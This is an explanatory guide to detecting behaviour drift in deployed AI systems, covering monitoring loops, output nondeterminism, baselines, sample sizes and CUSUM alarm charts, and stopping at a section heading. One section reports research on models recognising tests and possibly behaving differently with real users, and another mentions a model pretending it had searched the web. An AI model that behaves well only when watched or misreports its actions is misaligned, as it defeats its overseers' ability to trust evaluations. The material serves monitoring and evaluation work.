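# Behaviour drift in deployed AI systems: how monitoring misses it, why warnings are dismissed, and how to make corrections work

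## How a deployed AI system is watched and corrected, and where that can fail

Behaviour drift is an unintended change over time in how a deployed AI system, meaning one that real users depend on, behaves. The system may be a chatbot, a fraud filter, a sales forecast or a self-driving car, and the change may happen overnight or build up over months. For software built on a language model (a model that produces text), *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) lists the usual forms: less accurate work, refusals of requests the system used to accept, and output that the next program in the chain can no longer read.

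Ordinary monitoring software counts crashes and slow responses, but drift often causes neither. An answer can arrive on time and in good grammar and still be worse than last month's. The people who run an AI system therefore have to monitor its behaviour and step in when it goes wrong. They have few established practices to follow. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report that one expert at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, complained that nobody had a clear plan for what to do after finding something odd.

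### The loop

A shop's support assistant, for example, answers customers' questions about refunds. The shop collects signals of how the assistant behaved, such as ratings, complaints, logs, or the results of probes (fixed test questions that staff ask repeatedly to see whether its answers have changed). A person, or a program with a set threshold, then judges whether these signals indicate a problem. If they do, someone corrects the system by rewriting its instructions, repairing a server, retraining the model or going back to an earlier version. The process repeats as the corrected system answers more customers.

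Control engineers have long described thermostats and chemical plants this way. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, applied the idea to the study of accidents. Her field, system safety, began with the aerospace engineers who built American intercontinental missiles in the 1950s, as she recounts in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she gives four conditions for controlling any process. The controller, which can be a device or a person, needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of what state it is in and how that state can change. The last condition is easy to overlook, but it matters because people don't correct an assistant they believe is working.

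The controller's picture depends on the feedback it receives. The *STPA Handbook*, a manual for analysing hazards by Leveson and John Thomas, describes how bad feedback can lead to an accident. When feedback is missing, late or wrong, the controller's picture stops matching reality, and the controller then does something unsafe or fails to do something necessary.

### Where the loop breaks

Undetected drift is a failure at the second step. The behaviour changes, but the data being collected doesn't show it. For example, the shop's probes may all concern refunds when the answers about delivery have got worse. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites another researcher's work on AI agents, in which measured accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Monitoring only accuracy would have missed this change.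 Bajaj distinguishes incidental blindness, where a suitable measurement exists but nobody has installed it, from structural blindness, where no signal now available would show the fault. Incidental blindness can be fixed by installing the missing monitor, but structural blindness needs a new kind of measurement, such as paying people to grade answers.

Bajaj classified 36 publicly documented failures and found that 53% had been silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The exact figure deserves little weight because the sample is small, one independent researcher assembled it, and one of the six classes of failure counts as silent by definition. Several of the incidents are not drift (one concerns a lawyer who filed court citations that ChatGPT had invented), and failures that end up in court records are not a random sample. Even so, the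 sample would have to be very unrepresentative for silent failure to be rare.

A dismissed anomaly is a failure at the third step. The signal arrives, but people explain it away or don't pass it on. An anomaly is an observation that does not fit the baseline (the stored measurement of behaviour at a known good time) and has not yet been identified as noise or a real change. Leveson's example is the space shuttle Challenger. Data from earlier flights showed hot gas leaking past and eroding the O-rings, the seals in the booster joints, and engineers had raised concerns about how the seals behaved in the cold. NASA launched anyway. Some people at NASA also knew long before the accident that the second O-ring gave no real backup, but that knowledge never entered the database at the Marshall Space Flight Center, and those who decided on the launch did not have it. A dismissal can also happen,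 then, because evidence never reaches the people making the decision, even if no one misjudges the evidence they have.

Treating every signal as real can also cause failures. The software on NASA's Mars Polar Lander registered sensor noise as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines while the spacecraft was still in the air.

An ineffective correction is a failure at the fourth step, where people noticed the problem, judged it correctly and acted, but the system still misbehaves. Leveson distinguishes a wrong command from a right command that the process does not carry out. Similarly, the shop may add an instruction that does not address the fault, or a good instruction that reaches the website's assistant but not the one in the phone app. Delay makes it harder to tell whether a correction worked. If complaints take two weeks to arrive, staff will still be reading about the old system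 for two weeks after the correction. They may conclude that a sound fix has failed and add a second one.

These failures also make each other harder to detect. Suppose the assistant drifts in March, nobody notices, and the staff record a new baseline in April. That baseline now includes the drifted behaviour, so later comparisons won't show the drift. Dismissing warnings has a similar effect, but more slowly. Staff who have written off three bad weeks as noise are likely to raise the alarm threshold to reduce alerts, so the next real change has to be larger before anyone investigates.

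A partial correction may hide a fault most effectively, because it removes the symptom that people were watching. In December 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that its software on one type of chip sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and its engineers installed a workaround. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the workaround also masked a deeper fault in the same part of the code. That fault surfaced only in August 2025, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause.

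### What makes behaviour drift

The common sources, with an example of each:

- A retrained model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, and the new version flattered its users to excess.
- A changed prompt or product setting. The shop tells its assistant to keep answers short, and the assistant stops mentioning the exceptions to the refund policy.
- An infrastructure fault. A routing error at Anthropic sent some requests to servers meant for much longer inputs, 0.8% of one model's traffic at first and 16% in the worst hour.
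- Changed inputs. Shoppers' habits move on, and a grocery forecast goes on ordering for last year's demand.
- Changed users. Students take up an assistant that its makers tested on accountants.

Only the retrained model has new weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. A model with frozen weights can still drift because its input can change, and that input includes much more than the sentence a customer types. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists what an AI agent (a language model that calls tools and acts in steps) works from: the user's goal, the conversation so far, memory and retrieved documents, the available tools, and the state of the world outside, including the clock, files, databases and web pages. A change in any of these can produce a different result from the same weights. If someone edits the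 shop's policy page tonight, an assistant that looks the policy up will answer differently tomorrow. Bajaj adds that the input can change without anyone editing it, as when a conversation grows until it fills the context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take in at once.

Drift can also occur when the model's behaviour hasn't changed. If the housing market falls, a model that estimates house prices will return the same figure for the same three-bedroom house as it did last year, and that figure will now be too high. Machine learning researchers call this concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and right answers, and had studied it extensively before chatbots existed. Detecting it here requires comparing the estimates with actual sale prices, because this month's outputs would match last month's. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language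 Models*, points out that the older research mostly concerned changes in the data, whereas a deployed language model can also drift through its retrieval system, its tools, user feedback or the policy that governs its refusals.

*Engineering a Safer World* describes this more generally as asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes and the parts that relied on it do not. Leveson's example is the pacemaker, whose designers assumed the patient would be an adult lying quietly in the doctor's office during programming. Doctors then began to implant the devices in children, which was enough to invalidate the old safety analysis even if the device itself stayed the same. Her remedy, which is modest and quite practical for AI, is to write the assumptions down where someone can find them later and check whether they still hold.

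Some evidence suggests that it is often better to look for a fault outside the learned model first. Daniel Papasian and Todd Underwood, two engineers at Google, reviewed 96 breakdowns of a large machine-learning pipeline over fifteen years and traced 60 to causes not directly related to machine learning, many of them ordinary faults in distributed computing. Their review covered one company's pipeline before today's language models, so the proportion may be different for other systems.

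*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) observes that a model's behaviour may change while its public name stays the same, and that such changes are often mixed. For example, a model may invent fewer facts but refuse more requests, or become warmer but flatter users more. Whether the shop sees an improvement or a decline then depends on which effect it measures.

### Noise, false alarms, misses and delay

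Suppose the shop runs 200 refund probes on its assistant every morning. At baseline the assistant gets 5% of them wrong, or about ten. The count may be seven one morning and fourteen another even though nothing has changed, and this variation is called noise.

The staff set an alarm to sound when the assistant gives eighteen or more wrong answers in a morning. If the errors are independent of one another, chance alone sets it off on about 1.2% of mornings, or once in twelve weeks. Each of these is a false alarm, an alert raised when nothing has changed. The assistant then drifts, and its true error rate rises from 5% to 8%. It now gives sixteen wrong answers on a typical morning, still below the limit. The alarm sounds on only about a third of mornings, and each of the others is a miss, meaning that the monitor fails to detect a real change. The first alert comes, on average, on the third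 morning after the change, and this wait is called the detection delay.

If the staff lower the limit to fifteen wrong answers, the average wait drops to under two mornings, but false alarms come about every thirteen days, often enough that people learn to ignore them. With the same 200 probes and the same simple rule, the shop can shorten the wait only by accepting more false alarms.

This trade-off comes from industrial quality control, where inspectors sampled goods from a production line and had to decide when the line itself had changed. Xie traces the mathematics to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page on continuous inspection and proposes treating a deployed language model as the same kind of problem. The alarm time is the first moment when a running statistic, here the morning's count of wrong answers, crosses a chosen limit. The designer sets the limit to keep false alarms tolerable, then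 looks for the statistic that detects a real change with the shortest delay.

In some industries, most of the delay in detecting drift comes from waiting for the data to analyse. Customers may have one to three months to dispute a card payment, so a bank that uses disputes to measure its fraud filter's accuracy may not know this month's error rate for another one to three months.

### Why a language model answers differently each time

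A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the first token has a 60% chance of being "yes" and a 40% chance of being "no", about four runs in ten will begin with "no", and the rest of the text will build on that answer. Hydari and Iqbal describe how, in an agent, one different token can lead to a different search query or tool call, and so to a different decision on a customer's refund.

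Operators can turn this randomness off by setting a parameter called temperature to 0, which makes the software always take the most probable token. The same prompt can still produce different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that engineers got 80 different answers when they ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0, and explains the cause.

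Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. Add 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtract 10²⁰, and the computer returns 0, because the 0.1 got lost in rounding; do the subtraction first and it returns 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds. The size of the batch depends in turn on how busy the server is. Other people's traffic therefore changes the last digits of a calculation that has nothing to do with them. (A popular explanation blames parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines ran the same matrix multiplication on a graphics chip 1,000 times and got the same result to the last bit, so that is not the main cause.)

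Tiny differences matter only when the choice between tokens is close. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that at temperature 0, they can change the output when the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that with random sampling, they had a negligible effect on tokens whose probability was near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. This noise should therefore be concentrated in borderline cases. The shop cares more about these cases, such as a customer who asks for a refund a day late, than about customers who are plainly owed one.

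An unchanged model's answers can vary enough to mislead. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of OpenAI's models from March and June 2023, they also put questions to the same version twice. Its answers disagreed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which cites their work. Chishti and colleagues found that a database function Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for them passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They took this as a hint that something had changed on the provider's side. It may have, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, and chance could explain the failure about as well. To choose between those explanations, they would have needed to know how often an unchanged Sonnet 4 fails that test.

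## Measuring normal behaviour before looking for change

Chishti and colleagues did not have a normal failure rate for Claude Sonnet 4. The people who run a system have to measure that rate while the system is still working well. They choose the behaviours to watch, write probes for them, freeze the wording and settings, and store the answers as a baseline. They then compare the unchanged system with itself (the null test) and work out the smallest change they could reliably detect (the resolution of the measurement).

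Researchers often don't report a test's resolution, the smallest change it can detect. Jerry Kaplan of Stanford reviewed earlier studies of behaviour drift in deployed models for *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, and found that none reported it. When such a study finds no change, a reader can't tell whether the model didn't change or the test was too weak to detect it.

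### Choosing what to watch

Monitoring can't detect a change in a behaviour that nobody measures. Kaplan found an example while testing whether a model would take resources it didn't need. He first filled the model's conversation history with 100 exchanges of harmful medical advice, written as though the model had given it. The rate of acceptable answers was within one percentage point of the rate after 100 exchanges of correct advice. But after the harmful advice, the model left 55 of 790 probes blank because it reasoned until it ran out of room, compared with none after the correct advice. A score based only on the answers would not have shown this difference, which Kaplan saw because he counted the blanks separately.

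The shop's list should therefore include more than wrong answers about refunds. The shop should count refusals, blank replies, broken formatting and errors about delivery separately, because an average over all of them can hide a large change in one. If the shop averages ten behaviours and one gets 20 points worse, the average moves by two points. Kaplan's first trial run covered seven traits with 282 probes. After he trained a model on harmful medical advice, its overall score fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, but its score for declining unneeded resources fell by about 18 points.

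Keeping separate counts makes false alarms more likely. Twenty independent scores, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will produce at least one 64% of the time when nothing has changed. The shop can set a stricter limit for each score, or it can retest any score that moved, using new questions. Kaplan retested, and the 18-point fall shrank to 12. Some shrinkage is normal, because when someone picks out a trait for its large change, part of that change is usually due to chance.

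### Writing the probes and freezing them

A probe needs an answer that is easy to score. Wording varies far more than substance, so comparing the text with last month's is not a fair test. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts repeatedly to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. The number of different texts was 24% of the number of runs at temperature 0 and 99% at temperature 0.7. Most of those texts may have meant the same thing, but she compared only their words, so she could not tell. Sorting answers into a few categories, such as "grants the refund", "refuses" and "asks for the receipt", avoids the problem of varied wording. Kaplan also required that no reasonable reviewer would dispute which category was the right one.

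If the probes are so easy that the assistant already passes all of them, they can't show an improvement, and a slight decline may not produce a wrong answer. Kaplan advises writing questions on which the model initially scores between the top and bottom of the scale.

Everything that could affect the result has to stay fixed, including the wording of the probes, the system's instructions, the model version where the provider allows it, the temperature and the amount of reasoning. When Nicholson swapped in synonyms, the share of different texts at temperature 0 rose from 24% to 57%. An employee who tidies up the probes can therefore make it look as if the system's behaviour has changed.

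The probes should run at the settings that customers get. Setting the temperature to 0 for the probes alone would reduce the noise, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless temperature 0 is what one wants to study. It can hide a change that customers will notice. For example, an assistant might go from answering a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time at its normal setting to 70%, but at temperature 0 it would still pick the likelier answer and pass.

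The judge model (the AI that scores the answers) must also stay fixed. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 pick the better of two models' answers to each of 500 prompts, under eight versions of its instructions. One version asked for the verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions. It lowered the overall score by about four points on a 100-point scale, although the answers were the same.

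### Comparing the system with itself

The shop should now run its 200 refund probes at least twice and store the answers. If the only baseline run happens to go unusually well, later runs will look worse by comparison. Kaplan encountered this problem in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), his earlier study of changes that make models cheaper to run. With a single baseline sample, about half the variance in a modified model's score was shared with the other modified models tested on the same prompt. Averaging two baseline samples cut the correlation between those scores from 0.49 to 0.12.

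Running an unchanged system twice also gives the shop its null test, which shows how much the error count varies when nothing has changed. If the assistant always gets the same ten questions wrong and the rest right, the two runs will agree exactly. If it instead has a 5% chance of getting each question wrong, the two counts will typically differ by three or four, and occasionally by eight or nine. The error rate is 5% in both cases, so the shop can't know which one applies until it repeats the run.

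Repeated runs of the same agent often differ by more than people expect. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs of an identical set-up, depending on the set-up. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. The runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text, after which the agents pursued different solutions. An operator who ran one such agent once in May and once in June, and saw a four-point fall, would have little evidence that the agent had changed.

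Refusals vary as well. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, twenty times each, at various temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different decisions on different tries. Even at temperature 0, 5% to 12% did, though some of that variation came from the judge. The instability was concentrated in requests where the right response is debatable. In one model examined more closely, 89% of copyright-related requests were unstable, compared with none of the self-harm requests. This suggests that the shop should record how much responses normally vary for each type of question, as well as for the whole set.

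The judge adds its own noise. When Yorke reran her default judge unchanged on the same day, the overall score moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the individual verdicts changed between win, tie and loss. Nearly equal numbers changed in each direction, so they mostly cancelled in the average. The amount of noise also differs greatly between judges. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that the share of items on which an unchanged judge varied at temperature 0 ranged from 0.13% for one Claude model to between 5% and 10% for another.

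Kaplan's judge, by contrast, gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 answers again. It had the easier task of sorting single answers into categories, whereas Yorke's judge had to rank pairs that were often close. 43% of the verdicts from Yorke's judge changed where it had rated the pair a tie, and only about 5% where it had clearly preferred one answer. In either case, a single changed verdict is poor evidence of drift.

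A null test covers only the conditions it ran under. Two runs within the same quiet hour share a server and a similar load, so they will probably agree more closely than runs a week apart. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's scores differed by up to three points between server instances. The shop should spread its repeats over the times and servers that its later measurements will use.

### How small a change the probes can detect

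Say the assistant gives wrong answers to 2% of customer questions, and the shop wants to know if that rises to 3%. The calculation has four steps.

1. A failure rate *p* measured on *n* independent answers has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The difference between two versions has the sum of their variances, here (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97)/*n*, or 0.0487/*n*. Its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation.
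2. To keep false alarms to 5%, the shop reacts only to differences of more than 1.96 standard errors.
3. To detect a real change 80% of the time (statisticians call this 80% power), the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that limit, so 2.8 in all.
4. Setting 0.01 equal to 2.8 standard errors gives *n* = 2.8² × 0.0487 / 0.01², or about 3,800 answers from each version.

The same formula gives these sizes for other changes:

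| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Answers needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 8% | 1,060 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

With 200 answers from each of two mornings, the shop could reliably detect a rise from 5% to about 13%, but not a much smaller one. An alarm rule that accumulates evidence over many mornings can detect smaller rises. Halving the detectable change takes roughly four times as many answers. Rare and serious failures take the most answers to track this way, as the last row shows.

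Those 3,800 answers must be independent, and answers to rewordings of the same question usually are not. If the shop asks "Can I return opened headphones?" in six wordings and the assistant has the headphone policy wrong, it will probably get all six wrong. The standard correction multiplies the required number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of wordings and *r* is the correlation between their results. With six wordings and a correlation of 0.4, the factor is 3, so the shop would need about 11,500 answers, or 1,900 questions in six wordings each. Rewording still helps, since the shop would otherwise have to write 3,800 questions, but it helps much less than the number of answers suggests.

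Factors of this size occur in practice. Miller found that the true standard error for a reading test in which many questions share a passage was three times the naive one. In Kaplan's data, rewordings multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. He points out that a well-known test of whether training has made a model broadly harmful uses eight questions. Collecting thousands of answers to those questions gives little evidence of how the model would answer others.

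Asking both versions the same questions further reduces the number needed, because neither version can get an easier set and the effect of question difficulty largely cancels out. Suppose that, of every 1,000 questions, both versions fail 15, only the old one fails another 5, and only the new one fails another 15. The failure rates are still 2% and 3%, but only the 20 questions on which the versions disagree add noise to the comparison. The variance falls from 0.0487 to 0.0199, and 1,560 questions are enough. Miller shows that the variance of the difference is generally the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, so the gain depends on how much the versions tend to fail the same questions.

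Asking each question several times and averaging the scores adds to the gain from pairing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise due to variation in a model's answers from the noise due to the choice of questions. Averaging reduces only the first. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two unpaired scores for a model that solves about half the problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this threshold to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

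Running the same 200 probes on nineteen mornings produces 3,800 answers, which measure the assistant's error rate on those 200 questions very precisely. They are much weaker evidence of its error rate on questions customers ask outside that set.

### An instrument tested on drift of known size

Kaplan carried out this whole procedure and then checked it on models he had deliberately made worse by measured amounts, as a laboratory checks a scale with known weights.

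Kaplan tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can't. He wrote 30 questions on self-interest (does the model turn down resources and access that its task doesn't need?) and 30 on oversight (does it accept being stopped or modified?). He worded each question six ways, which made 180 probes per set. A third set had 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark, with no rewordings. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, sorted the answers into categories.

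To create the drift, he fine-tuned the models, training them further on 6,000 medical questions with answers. In some versions every answer was correct. In others he replaced a share of the answers with subtly harmful advice, in steps from 1% to 100% for Qwen and at 75%, 90% and 100% for Llama. He always compared these with the version trained on correct advice, because even harmless fine-tuning changes a model. Training on correct medical advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points.

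The null test compared two samples from the same model set-up, for 40 set-ups. The samples typically differed by about three points on self-interest, and the difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40, as a 5% error rate predicts. With reasoning on, Qwen gave acceptable answers about 95% of the time, and the self-interest set could detect a change of about 3 points. With reasoning off, or on Llama, answers varied more, and the smallest detectable change was between 6.5 and 11 points. For the 35 harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points.

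In the self-interest comparisons, the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability and the models' own randomness for 73% to 96%. The rest came from real differences between versions, which varied from question to question. An operator with a similar set-up should therefore spend money on more questions before a better judge. This advice assumes that the operator's judge is as steady as Kaplan's, which the null test can check.

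The experiment's main finding is about reasoning. The table shows the change in acceptable self-interest answers, in percentage points, compared with the version trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
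| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen appeared unaffected until 90% of its training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew, though the change at 25% was too small to separate from noise. The medical answers followed the same pattern. When 75% of the training data was harmful, the model gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

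A little reasoning kept most of the drift out of the answers. At 75% harmful data, letting the model reason for up to 256 tokens reduced the change from 21 points to 5, even though that is only a few sentences and the model often didn't get to finish. Kaplan also replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots or of one repeated sentence. This seemed to reduce the drift too, but by less and with less certainty.

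Kaplan also scored the reasoning, and found that the model planned something harmful and then wrote a harmless answer in under 2% of replies. He thinks it more likely that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning restores the effect of its original safety training. His data don't show which explanation is right. Part of the effect also arises because reasoning moves every version close to 100%, which leaves little room for differences.

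The 90% figure is uncertain because it rests on one training run each at 90%, 95% and 99%. With reasoning on, Kaplan measured many of the versions on different server instances, whose readings can differ by about as much as the smallest change he could detect. When the model ran out of room for a reply, he discarded the reply and asked again, but those long deliberations may have shown more of the drift. When he instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens, a change of about four points appeared at 75%, so some drift probably reached the answers earlier than the table suggests. The gap of about 29 points between reasoning on and off is far too large for these problems to explain.

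The finding may not carry over to other systems, because both models are small, the harm was deliberate, and Kaplan tested no provider's update and no large commercial model. Checking is still worthwhile, since it costs an operator almost nothing and many operators shorten or disable reasoning to save money. A baseline recorded with full reasoning does not apply to the cheaper setting, so the shop needs a baseline for every setting it uses or might switch to.

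### When the model recognises the test

Probes can also mislead if the model can distinguish them from customer requests. It may behave well on the probes and differently with customers, so a steady probe score would not show that its behaviour with customers has stayed the same.

Current models can tell tests from real conversations. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. Because the study measured only what models can do when asked directly, it doesn't show that a model looks for tests unasked or acts differently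 when it finds one.

The evidence on that point conflicts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested in models' written reasoning changed how often the models acted covertly. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who made similar changes in open reasoning models and found small effects at most. Searching the reasoning for such thoughts is a common check. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses it on a newly developed model but cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

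Two judge models rated Kaplan's own probes 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to be part of a test. He checked whether answers drifted least on the most test-like questions, as one would expect if recognising a test suppressed the drift, but the correlation across the 30 self-interest questions was essentially zero. Qwen mentioned being tested most often, on 75% of probes, when its history contained harmful examples, and in that condition its answers hadn't changed at all.

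For drift that arose as a side effect of training, this is reasonable evidence that his results were not caused by the model recognising the questions. It can't rule out that a model recognises all 30 questions equally well and behaves differently with real users, because he had no real users' questions to compare. He also did not test a model that conceals its behaviour on purpose.

If a model's ability to recognise tests biases its scores equally before and after an update, the bias cancels out when the scores are compared. But if the update makes the model better at recognising tests, its score may improve while its treatment of customers stays the same or gets worse. How much this matters depends on the behaviour. There is no evident reason for a shop's AI assistant to quote the refund deadline correctly only in tests. Safety training, however, uses test-like questions, so it may have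 reduced a model's willingness to deceive only in tests.

More realistic probes reduce the problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT conversations. It seemed to recognise the tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. The shop can take its probes from customers' real messages, with names removed and spelling mistakes left in.

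### Fixed questions and fresh ones

A fixed set of probes gives the most precise comparison, and because the old answers are saved, it works even after the old version is no longer available. But the questions can go out of date, as when the shop begins to sell furniture and the probes are still about headphones. Developers may also tune the assistant until it passes these questions, and published questions can end up in a model's training data.

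Freshly drawn questions reflect what customers ask now, but a change in the questions looks like a change in the assistant. If complaints about damaged parcels double after Christmas, the error rate may rise even though the model and its instructions are the same. Williams and colleagues found large movements of this kind when they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. The median variation while a single model was in service was greater than the median change from one model to the next, although changes to the models' instructions during those periods may explain part of that variation.

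*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh one. It also proposes measuring the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose a different outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. This statistic catches changes that cancel out in the totals, for instance when an update declines ten requests that the old version answered and answers ten that the old version declined. It misses a right answer that turns wrong, because both count as answering, so the shop still has to score the answers. The statistic also needs a null test, which compares two runs of the old version, because an unchanged system does not always choose the same outcome for the same request. If those two runs differ on 6% of requests, a figure of 7% after an update is no cause for concern.

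The two approaches can also be combined. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an existing model, kept everything up to a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply, so both models answered the same fresh questions. For types of misbehaviour that later became at least 1.5 times more or less common in real use, this method had correctly predicted the direction of change in 84% of cases. For the types that OpenAI also had a conventional test for, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the conventional test.

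The method's forecast was much too low for one behaviour, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2, mainly because the simulated set-up did not match the real one closely enough. Sample size also limits the method. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a sample of one million.

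The shop could keep its 200 fixed probes and add a fresh sample of customers' questions each month, putting those questions to both the current version of the assistant and the previous one while both still run. Before retiring old probes, it should run the old and new sets on the same version, and it should keep the original baseline. Otherwise, it can only measure change from how the assistant behaved when each new set was introduced.

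## Setting alarms that catch slow changes as well as sudden ones

The shop's first alarm rule, eighteen or more wrong answers out of 200, used only the current morning's count, so it couldn't combine evidence from several mornings. Two weeks that average thirteen wrong answers are strong evidence of a change, even though a single morning with thirteen means very little.

### A fixed limit

Factories have used fixed-limit control charts since the 1920s. (Statisticians call them Shewhart charts, after their inventor, Walter Shewhart.) To set one up, the shop would:

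1. Take the baseline mean, here 10 wrong answers a morning.
2. Work out how much the count normally varies. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 3.1.
3. Put the limit three standard deviations above the mean, at 19.2, so that twenty wrong answers trigger the alarm.
4. Compare each morning's count with the limit.

An unchanged assistant reaches twenty on about one morning in 375. The formula in step 2 assumes independent errors, so the variation in the shop's own null tests is a better guide.

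People usually compare alarm rules by their average run length, which is the average number of measurements before an alarm. It should be long while nothing has changed and short after a change. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average run length of 370 for a normally distributed measurement with three-sigma limits (three standard deviations on either side of the mean) when nothing has changed. If the mean shifts by one standard deviation, the average run length is still 44. For the shop, such a shift means about three more wrong answers every morning, and 44 mornings, or about six weeks, is too long to wait for an alarm.

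### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far the measurements have exceeded the baseline:

*S* today = max(0, *S* yesterday + *x* − *μ* − *k*)

Here *x* is today's count and *μ* is the baseline mean. Subtracting the allowance *k* each day keeps ordinary noise from building up in the total *S*. If *S* would fall below zero, it resets to zero. The alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. The usual advice is to set *k* to half the shift one wants to catch.

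To catch a shift of one standard deviation, the shop sets *k* to 1.5 wrong answers (roughly 0.5 standard deviations) and *h* to 15 (roughly 5). Each morning it subtracts 11.5 from the count and adds the result to the total. In this example, the assistant's true error rate rises from 5% to 6.5% on morning 4.

| Morning | Wrong answers | Count minus 11.5 | Running total *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −2.5 | 0 |
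| 2 | 12 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 11 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 16 | +4.5 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 12 | +0.5 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 10 | −1.5 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 15 | +3.5 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 13 | +1.5 | 10.5 |
| 11 | 12 | +0.5 | 11.0 |
| 12 | 14 | +2.5 | 13.5 |
| 13 | 15 | +3.5 | 17.0 (alarm) |

No morning comes near the fixed limit of twenty, and two of the mornings after the change look normal, but the CUSUM still detects it on the tenth morning. The total also helps date the change. It was last at zero on morning 3, so the staff should look first at what happened around morning 4. Dividing the total of 17 by the ten mornings since then and adding 11.5 gives the new level of 13.2 wrong answers a morning.

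This method comes from Page's 1954 paper. Machine learning researchers often call it the Page–Hinkley test and write it in a different but mathematically equivalent form, as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) explains. ISO's *Control charts* (2021) is an international standard for setting it up.

### What each chart costs

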